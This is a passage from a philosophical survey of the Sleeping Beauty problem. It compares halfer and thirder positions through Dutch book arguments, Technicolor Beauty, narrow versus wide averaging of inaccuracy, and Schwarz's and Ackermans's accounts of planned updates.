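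Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, accepts all these calculations but denies that a causal halfer is irrational. In his version, Beauty can pay $40 at each awakening for a bet that returns $100 if the coin landed Heads. Whatever she does at the other awakening, a causal halfer expects to be $10 better off if she accepts now, but if she always accepts, she expects to lose $10 overall. Schwarz compares her to someone playing a prisoner's dilemma against a clone. She would do better to refuse at every awakening, but she can control only one choice at a time. He thinks it is rational for her to accept despite the expected loss, just as causal decision theorists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem although people who take one usually leave richer. If he is right, Hitchcock's bets give causal decision theorists no reason to become thirders. Zhang (2026), in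 *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends 1/2 differently, arguing that causal decision theory is the wrong theory for this problem and that thirders, not halfers, are therefore open to a Dutch book.

### Conitzer's bets

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops that assumption and finds a set of bets that guarantees a loss for every evidential decision theorist, whether halfer or thirder.

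In his case Beauty wakes on both days, and again forgets Monday by Tuesday. The researchers toss a fair coin to decide whether Monday's room is white or black. They toss a second fair coin, marked "grey" and "opposite", to decide whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Suppose she wakes in a white room. Either it is Monday and the second coin landed Grey, or it is Monday and the second coin landed Opposite, or it is Tuesday after a black Monday and the second coin landed Opposite. Each of these worlds has exactly one awakening in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each gets 1/3. Her credence in Opposite is therefore 2/3, and by symmetry it is also 2/3 if she wakes in a black room.

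The bookie offers one bet on Sunday and another whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room:

| | Grey | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bet in a white or black room | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everyone accepts Sunday's bet, which has an expected value of $1. In the white room, a causal decision theorist values the new bet at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidential decision theorist thinks that if she accepts in a white room, she would almost certainly accept in a black one too, since the two situations are symmetrical. She therefore values the bet at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, accepts it, and is certain to lose $2 overall.

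Conitzer argues that evidential decision theorists mistakenly count the effects of one choice several times, and that halfers mistakenly fail to give extra credence to worlds with several indistinguishable awakenings. In the original problem these mistakes cancel, which is why evidential halfers seemed safe. In the new case the white and black awakenings are alike but Beauty can tell them apart, so halfers and thirders have the same credences and nothing offsets the double counting.

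An evidential decision theorist could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this hard to believe. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. The trap also works without memory loss, on two psychological twins who share a bank account and wake in separate rooms.

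These bets count against evidential decision theory but not directly against halfers, since no one disputes their credences in this case. The bets still weaken Briggs's case for averaging, which was addressed to evidential decision theorists. Of the four combinations, only the causal thirder is not vulnerable to any of Hitchcock's, Briggs's and Conitzer's bets.

### Technicolor Beauty

Briggs has another argument for the Thirder Rule, which does not depend on a decision theory. It uses Technicolor Beauty, a story from Titelbaum's *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (2008). Titelbaum wanted to show that purely self-locating information can rationally change a belief about the uncentred world. In the story, a friend on the research team rolls a fair die on Sunday night. If the result is odd, he shows Beauty a red piece of paper on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, if she wakes then. If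 it is even, he reverses the colours.

Suppose Beauty wakes and sees red paper. Under the Halfer Rule, this lowers her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the colour seems irrelevant, since red is as likely after Heads as after Tails and as likely on Monday as on Tuesday. On Sunday she gave a credence of 1/4 to each combination of coin and die. The red paper rules out Heads with an even roll, because in that world she wakes only once and sees blue. U gives 1/3 to each of the three remaining combinations. Each has only one centre where she could be, so the Halfer Rule and the Thirder Rule both give Heads 1/3, which is what the Thirder Rule gives without the paper. Blue paper would have led to the same result.

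Ordinary evidence could not lower a credence whichever way it turned out. That happens here because "Beauty sees red at some point" and "Beauty sees blue at some point" are both true if the coin lands Tails. Each had a probability of 3/4 on Sunday, and each makes Tails more likely. Zhang objects that the argument for 1/3 treats overlapping events as disjoint. But the Halfer Rule leads to 1/3 without doing so, by conditionalizing on the claim that Beauty sees red at some point. A halfer who wants to avoid this result needs a different rule, such as one that averages over all of Beauty's awakenings, including those where she sees the other colour.

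Briggs calls a rule stable if it gives the same result when we add irrelevant details to the description of a person's situation. The Halfer Rule is unstable even without a helpful friend. Briggs credits Robert Stalnaker with the observation that Beauty could toss a coin of her own ten times whenever she wakes. Any particular string of results has a probability of 1/1024 at each awakening. After she sees one, the Halfer Rule gives her a credence in Heads of 1/(3 − 1/1024), barely above 1/3, while the Thirder Rule gives exactly 1/3. Birdsong or a stray thought could have the same effect as the coin tosses, so the Halfer Rule gives 1/2 only if the two Tails awakenings are alike in every detail that Beauty notices.

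This is because a world with more awakenings is more likely to contain any given experience. Unlike the Halfer Rule, the Thirder Rule already accounts for this by multiplying by N(W). Kierland and Monton describe a similar case, in which Beauty wears blue pyjamas on one day and red on the other without knowing which comes first, and they say that all the essentials of the problem are unchanged. Under Briggs's definitions, though, Beauty no longer has to choose between their two goals once she sees the colour, because the total and the average are then the same and both lead to 1/3.

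Conitzer (2015) argues in *A devastating example for the Halfer Rule* that the rule sometimes prescribes credences that nobody could reasonably hold. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days, forgets Monday by Tuesday, and each day sees the result of a new fair coin toss. If she sees Heads, she can rule out only the world where both coins land Tails, so by the Halfer Rule her credence that the two results match should be 1/3, and likewise if she sees Tails. The Thirder Rule gives the sensible answer of 1/2 in both cases, because she sees the same result twice if the coins match.

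Briggs also concludes that if evidential decision theorists must follow the Halfer Rule, the rule's instability counts against their theory. Briggs says this is perhaps a weak reason against it, since people are rarely in Beauty's position and evidential decision theory may have other merits.

### Practical and epistemic rationality

Briggs raises the objection that the argument confuses practical with epistemic rationality, since it lets a view about how to choose actions affect one's credence that a coin landed Heads. Briggs accepts that the argument mixes the two, but replies that nearly every argument for having credences that obey the laws of probability does the same. Dutch book arguments rely on the premise that one should not expose oneself to a sure loss of money. Representation theorems derive a person's credences from her preferences, and start from requirements on those preferences.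 Arguments from accuracy may have a purely epistemic goal, but they still need an account of the best means to it, which decision theory provides.

Kierland and Monton suspect that people estimate truth values largely for practical reasons, but they hold that the norm of accuracy governing these estimates is purely epistemic. Briggs can accept that norm, because the dispute over whether to add or average inaccuracies is about how to pursue accuracy when one opinion is evidence about another. The comparison with other arguments is more worrying for Briggs. Those arguments ordinarily require causal and evidential decision theorists to have the same credences, but Briggs's would have two people with the same evidence disagree about a coin toss because they disagree about Newcomb's problem.

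## Which awakenings an average should count

When Beauty sees red paper, Briggs's average leaves out the awakenings where she sees blue, because she knows she is not in one of them. One could instead average over every awakening in the experiment, including those she can now rule out. Both methods give 1/2 when she first wakes, but they can disagree once she learns more about where she is. Kierland and Monton do not distinguish the two. Schwarz gets the wider average by asking which change of belief Beauty should prefer on Sunday, before the experiment begins.

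### Choosing an update on Sunday

Schwarz starts with someone with perfect memory who is about to learn something and wants to respond in the way she expects will make her beliefs most accurate. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalization is the best response for claims whose truth does not change. For claims whose truth can change, such as "today is Monday", Schwarz scores each new belief by the facts at the time she will hold it. Her new credence in a claim should then equal her old credence that the claim would be true after the update, conditional on her having her new evidence at that time.

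On Sunday Beauty is certain that it will be Monday when she next wakes. Under this rule, she should therefore wake up certain that it is Monday, with a credence of 1/2 in Heads. Schwarz calls this steadfast halfing. It works well on Monday, but if the coin lands Tails, she will wake on Tuesday in exactly the same state, falsely certain that it is Monday.

Schwarz concludes that Beauty should take both awakenings into account. He says that a person undergoes doxastic fission when the result of her next update will occur at more than one later time, and that she should give all these occurrences equal weight when she chooses the update. In his 2017 blog post *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, he says he seems to be the only one who treats the puzzle as a case of fission.

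In Schwarz's version of the story, the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday only if the coin lands Tails. Schwarz denies that she ought to be certain that it is Monday after Heads, even though nobody interferes with her then, because what is rational for her cannot depend on a coin toss whose result she does not know. If it could, she would also have to be certain of Heads whenever the coin had landed Heads.

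He then divides each world's weight equally among its awakenings, so the Heads awakening gets 1/2 and each Tails awakening gets 1/4. Weighting the inaccuracy of her credence in Heads this way gives the expected average inaccuracy again, so the best credence on waking is 1/2. The same weights give her a credence of 3/4 that it is Monday.

If someone later tells her that it is Monday, she can rule out the Tuesday awakening. The remaining weights are 1/2 for Heads and 1/4 for Tails, so her credence in Heads rises to 2/3, as Lewis said it should. It makes no difference if she learns the day as soon as she wakes and plans for this on Sunday. Let m be the credence in Heads that she plans to have if she learns that it is Monday. Her opinion on Tuesday can now be a different one, so the part of her expected inaccuracy that depends on m is

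½(1 − m)² + ¼m²,

which is lowest at m = 2/3. Her Monday opinion gets a weight of only 1/4 in the Tails world because her Tuesday opinion takes the other 1/4.

### When the best update departs from the evidence

Schwarz agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence on waking supports 1/3, but he recommends 1/2 because he also gives weight to her earlier beliefs. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) argues more generally that people should keep beliefs their earlier evidence supported, even if their later evidence no longer does, and that dropping them would foreseeably make people's beliefs less accurate.

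Kierland and Monton trace the disagreement between thirders and halfers to different epistemic goals, while Schwarz thinks the two sides are answering different questions. Most arguments for 1/3 are about what Beauty's evidence supports when she wakes, while the standard argument for 1/2 is about how her beliefs should change after Sunday.

Schwarz illustrates the difference with a kind of case that thirders often use. In Cian Dorr's 2002 version, Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, and at first she remembers no earlier waking. If the coin landed Heads, her memory of Monday returns a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. On waking, she should give 1/4 to each combination of coin and day. If a minute passes and no memory returns, she can rule out the combination of Heads and Tuesday, and her credence in Heads falls to 1/3. Thirders say that her evidence is now the same as in the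 original problem, so her credence should be the same. Schwarz accepts that the evidence is the same, but in Dorr's case her Sunday update has two results whichever way the coin lands, so each awakening gets a weight of 1/4, whereas the single Heads awakening in the original problem gets 1/2.

Schwarz also concedes that Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss for halfers who follow causal decision theory. He regards this as a consequence of Beauty's predicament, and constructs bets that guarantee a loss for thirders who follow the same theory. On Sunday, a thirder accepts a bet that wins $8 on Heads and loses $7 on Tails. At each awakening she may then say "deal". If the coin landed Heads, saying it costs her $9. If it landed Tails, she wins a single $6 if she says it on both days. A causal thirder who is sure that she would also say it at the other awakening values the offer at ⅓ × (−9) + ⅔ ×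 6 = $1. She accepts, and loses $1 overall however the coin lands. Briggs's proof that causal thirders are safe from guaranteed losses does not cover this offer, because what Beauty wins at one awakening depends on what she does at the other.

A thirder can still ask why Beauty's Sunday credence should outweigh her present evidence. She remembers everything she knew about the coin on Sunday, and has lost only her knowledge of what day it is. Schwarz answers that, judged from Sunday, 1/2 is the most accurate credence she could plan to have. But that is true only if she averages her inaccuracy across awakenings. If she adds it up instead, the most accurate plan is a credence of 1/3, which is what the thirder thinks her evidence supports.

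### Fred and the two moons

Schwarz argues against adding inaccuracies with a case that involves no memory loss. Fred lives on the planet Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. Tonight, while he sleeps, a machine will scan and destroy his body and build a copy of it on Monday. If a fair coin lands Tails, the machine will build another copy on Tuesday. Averaging the copies' inaccuracies leaves Fred's credence in Heads at 1/2, while adding them lowers it to 1/3.

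Schwarz thinks adding gives the wrong answer here. If Fred adds, he knows tonight that he will wake with credence 1/3 in Heads, although his credence tonight is 1/2. This violates Reflection, the principle that your present credence in a claim about the world should equal the credence you expect to have later. Schwarz allows that people who may lose information can violate Reflection, but Fred is ideally rational and knows that he is.

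Reflection can also cause trouble for averaging. Suppose each copy learns which moon he is on as soon as he wakes. By Schwarz's weights, the copy on Monday should then have a credence of 2/3 in Heads. Fred knows this tonight, but his own credence is 1/2, so he disagrees with someone who will certainly exist and whom he regards as rational. If he adds instead, the Monday copy's credence is also 1/2. Schwarz could reply that Fred should consider the average credence of his copies. This is 2/3 after Heads and 1/3 after Tails, since the Tuesday copy has a credence of 0 in Heads. Its expected value is therefore 1/2, the same as Fred's credence. But that reply assumes that Fred should average over his copies.

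The example is also unlikely to persuade Kierland and Monton. They reject adding up inaccuracy across duplicates, but permit it in Sleeping Beauty because all the opinions belong to one person. Schwarz treats the two cases alike, since personal identity plays no part in his account.

### Many inaccurate successors

Schwarz's other objection to adding is that it can favor having more later selves even when they are less accurate. Suppose accuracy is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. A person with a credence of 0.9 in a truth scores 0.99, and one with a credence of 0.1 scores 0.19. A hundred people with a credence of 0.1 score 19 in total, so if we add scores, it is better to split into a hundred badly mistaken people than to remain one person who is nearly right.

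Measuring inaccuracy reverses the problem. One person with a credence of 0.1 in a truth has an inaccuracy of 0.81, while a hundred people with a credence of 0.9 in it have a total inaccuracy of 1. It would then be better to remain one badly mistaken person than to become a hundred people who are nearly right. Schwarz finds both conclusions repugnant, and thinks it odd that what rationality demands should depend on whether the scores are positive or negative.

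These examples compare outcomes with different numbers of believers, but Beauty's credence doesn't affect how many times she wakes. Adding a constant c to the score of every awakening changes her expected total by 1.5c whatever her credence in Heads, so 1/3 remains the best choice. We can therefore use the total to choose a credence without claiming that it measures how good it is to have more opinions.

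A related problem arises when people have opinions about different numbers of claims. Pettigrew (2018), in *The Population Ethics of Belief*, compares Phoebe, who has very accurate credences in a million propositions, with Daphne, who has credences in those and 999 million others. Each of Daphne's credences is only slightly more accurate than inaccurate. If we add up each person's accuracy, Daphne may have the higher total. Talbot reports in *Repugnant Accuracy* that Pettigrew accepts this kind of result because every way of avoiding it has equally implausible consequences. If we average, for example, an omniscient person does no better than someone with a single, perfectly accurate credence. Talbot avoids Pettigrew's conclusion by giving little or no value to accuracy about boring topics. That would not help with Beauty, because her opinions at every awakening are about the same coin.

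### Two kinds of average

Call an average narrow if it covers only the awakenings that fit Beauty's present evidence, and wide if it covers every awakening in the experiment. Suppose a world has probability P and contains N awakenings, of which n fit her present evidence. The weight of that world is then:

- P for the narrow average, provided that n is at least 1
- P × n/N for the wide average
- P × n for the total

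The best credence in Heads is the weight of the Heads worlds divided by the weight of all the worlds.

| What Beauty minimizes | On waking | On learning it is Monday | On seeing red paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Wide average, planned on Sunday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

When Beauty wakes, all the awakenings fit her evidence, so averaging inaccuracy over every awakening is the same as averaging it over only those that fit her evidence. Either way, Heads and Tails each have a weight of 1/2. If inaccuracy is totaled instead, Heads still has a weight of 1/2, but Tails has a weight of 1 because it involves two awakenings.

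When Beauty learns that it is Monday, one awakening in each world fits her evidence, so the narrow average and the total weight Heads and Tails equally. The wide average halves the weight of Tails, because only one of the two Tails awakenings is on Monday.

The red paper comes from Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty example. Heads has a probability of 1/2, but after Heads Beauty sees red only if the die roll is odd, so the probability that the coin lands Heads and she sees red is 1/4. After Tails, she sees red on one of the two days whatever the roll. Tails therefore has a weight of 1/2 in the narrow average and in the total, and 1/4 in the wide average.

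The total needs only one row because counting an awakening that Beauty can rule out does not change which credence minimizes it. Such an awakening adds an inaccuracy that does not depend on her present credence, and the total, unlike the average, is not divided by the number of awakenings.

Kierland and Monton say that minimizing either average or total inaccuracy gives Beauty a credence of 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. For the average, this is true only if it is the narrow one. They also say that nothing essential changes in their case of the blue and red pyjamas, which they meant to show that the puzzle does not depend on her having the same experiences twice. But the pyjamas work like the coloured paper, so someone who averages can keep Beauty's credence at 1/2 only by using the wide average. No row of the table has 1/2 in all three columns. Someone who minimizes total inaccuracy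 can accept both remarks, since the pyjamas leave Beauty's credence at 1/3 and learning the day raises it to 1/2.

Each kind of average therefore has a drawback for halfers. The narrow average keeps the credence at 1/2 when Beauty learns that it is Monday, but it has the instability that Briggs found in the Halfer Rule. The wide average avoids this instability, and Schwarz mentions its result for Technicolor Beauty as an answer to Briggs. But it leads to the credence of 2/3 that Kierland and Monton find implausible.

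### Repeating the experiment

De Bona imagines that the researchers repeat the experiment every week with a new coin toss, and that Beauty never remembers any earlier waking. Each time she wakes, she considers whether the coin for the current run landed Heads. However many runs there are, her best credence is 1/3 if she adds the inaccuracies of all her awakenings, and 1/2 if she averages within each run and then combines the runs.

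She could also average over all the awakenings in the series. Suppose there are two runs. With probability 1/4 both coins land Heads, and all her awakenings are in Heads runs. With probability 1/2 the coins land differently, and one awakening in three is in a Heads run. With probability 1/4 both land Tails, and none are. The best credence is the expected share of awakenings in Heads runs, which is

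¼ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ + ¼ × 0 = 5/12.

For three runs the same calculation gives 31/80, or about 0.39. As the number of runs grows, about half of them will almost certainly be Heads runs, and these contain a third of the awakenings. The best credence therefore approaches 1/3.

Someone who defends 1/2 by averaging now has to explain why each run should have its own average. The coins are independent, so it would be strange for other runs to affect Beauty's opinion about this one. But if the researchers reset her to the same state before every waking, her first update would determine her beliefs at all of them, so Schwarz's fission rule seems to require her to average over the whole series.

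### Ackermans's objections

Ackermans argues that Schwarz's principle does not even give 1/2 in the usual versions of the problem. In Lewis's version, as in Kierland and Monton's, the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday whichever way the coin lands. In Elga's, they also erase her memory of Tuesday if she wakes then. These erasures affect which of her later beliefs come directly from her Sunday update.

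In Lewis's version, if the coin lands Heads, Beauty wakes on Wednesday with no memories since Sunday. Her Wednesday beliefs therefore come directly from her Sunday update, and the Heads world has two awakenings to average over, Monday and Wednesday. The Tails world also has two, Monday and Tuesday, because on Wednesday she remembers Tuesday and updates from there. Each awakening has weight 1/4. She knows when it is Wednesday, so her Monday evidence rules out that awakening. This leaves one Heads awakening and two Tails awakenings, so the best credence in Heads is 1/3.

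In Elga's version the Tails world also has a Wednesday awakening of this kind, so each of its three awakenings gets a weight of 1/6. The credence in Heads is then

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 3/7.

The three versions differ only in what Beauty will remember on Wednesday. Ackermans finds it awkward that this difference should affect her credence on Monday, when she knows it is not Wednesday.

The problem is worse in a further example. After Tails, Beauty wakes on a million days and forgets each one. On every day except Monday and Tuesday, she learns at once what day it is. When she wakes without learning the day, her evidence is the same as in the original problem. But the two Tails awakenings that fit this evidence have a combined weight of one in a million, while the Heads awakening still has a weight of 1/2. By Schwarz's principle, her credence in Heads should be about 0.999998.

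Schwarz describes a similar difficulty in a footnote. Suppose you will die soon after waking tomorrow if a coin lands Heads, and live a long life if it lands Tails. Averaging over all your future beliefs would require you to wake up confident of Heads, so he recommends averaging only over the direct results of an update. This does not help with Ackermans's example, where all million awakenings are direct results because Beauty forgets. Schwarz's basic rule covers only repetitions of the same credence, so he could refuse to count awakenings with different evidence. But he thinks the rule should probably extend to them, and he relies on this extension when Beauty learns what day it is as soon as she wakes. He says he has no fully general rule.

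Ackermans suggests a revision on Schwarz's behalf, on which Beauty should average only over awakenings she cannot tell apart and add the results for the different groups. The Wednesday awakening then forms its own group and has no effect on her credence on Monday. The revision gives a credence of 1/2 on waking in all three versions and in the case with a million awakenings. If she learns later in the day that it is Monday, conditionalization raises her credence to 2/3.

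The revised principle makes Beauty's credence depend on when she learns the day. If she learns it immediately on waking, her Monday and Tuesday opinions are in different groups and each counts in full. Her best credence in Heads on Monday is then 1/2, as with the narrow average. If she learns it an hour later, her best credence is 2/3, although she ends up knowing the same thing about the day. Ackermans finds a similar effect with dreams. The principle leads to a credence in Heads of 1/3 if Beauty has lucid dreams on both mornings and then updates on waking, but 1/2 if she doesn't have the dreams.

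A defender could say that the most accurate plan changes when the researchers add a stage to the experiment. Ackermans replies that Beauty should then care about the accuracy of all the stages. Suppose someone will tell her the day an hour after she wakes on Monday. She knows on Sunday that she will respond by conditionalization, so her credences on waking also determine how accurate she will be after she learns the day. If she weights both stages equally and uses the Brier score for all three possible awakenings, she is no longer a halfer, because her best credences on waking are about 0.42 for Heads and Monday, 0.33 for Tails and Monday, and 0.24 for Tails and Tuesday.

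The exact figure depends on using the Brier score and weighting the stages equally. A halfer can avoid the result by counting only the first stage, but must then explain why accuracy an hour later does not matter. Minimizing total inaccuracy avoids this difficulty. If Beauty gives each awakening a credence of 1/3 and later conditionalizes on its being Monday, her credence in heads becomes 1/2, which also minimizes her expected total inaccuracy at that stage.

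Ackermans also questions whether averaging makes sense when Beauty is planning on Sunday. Kierland and Monton argued for averaging on the ground that Beauty should care only about the opinion she has now. On Sunday, though, she is planning opinions she will form later. If the coin lands Tails, she will hold two of them, each for as long as she would hold the single one after Heads, and Ackermans sees no reason for her to discount either.
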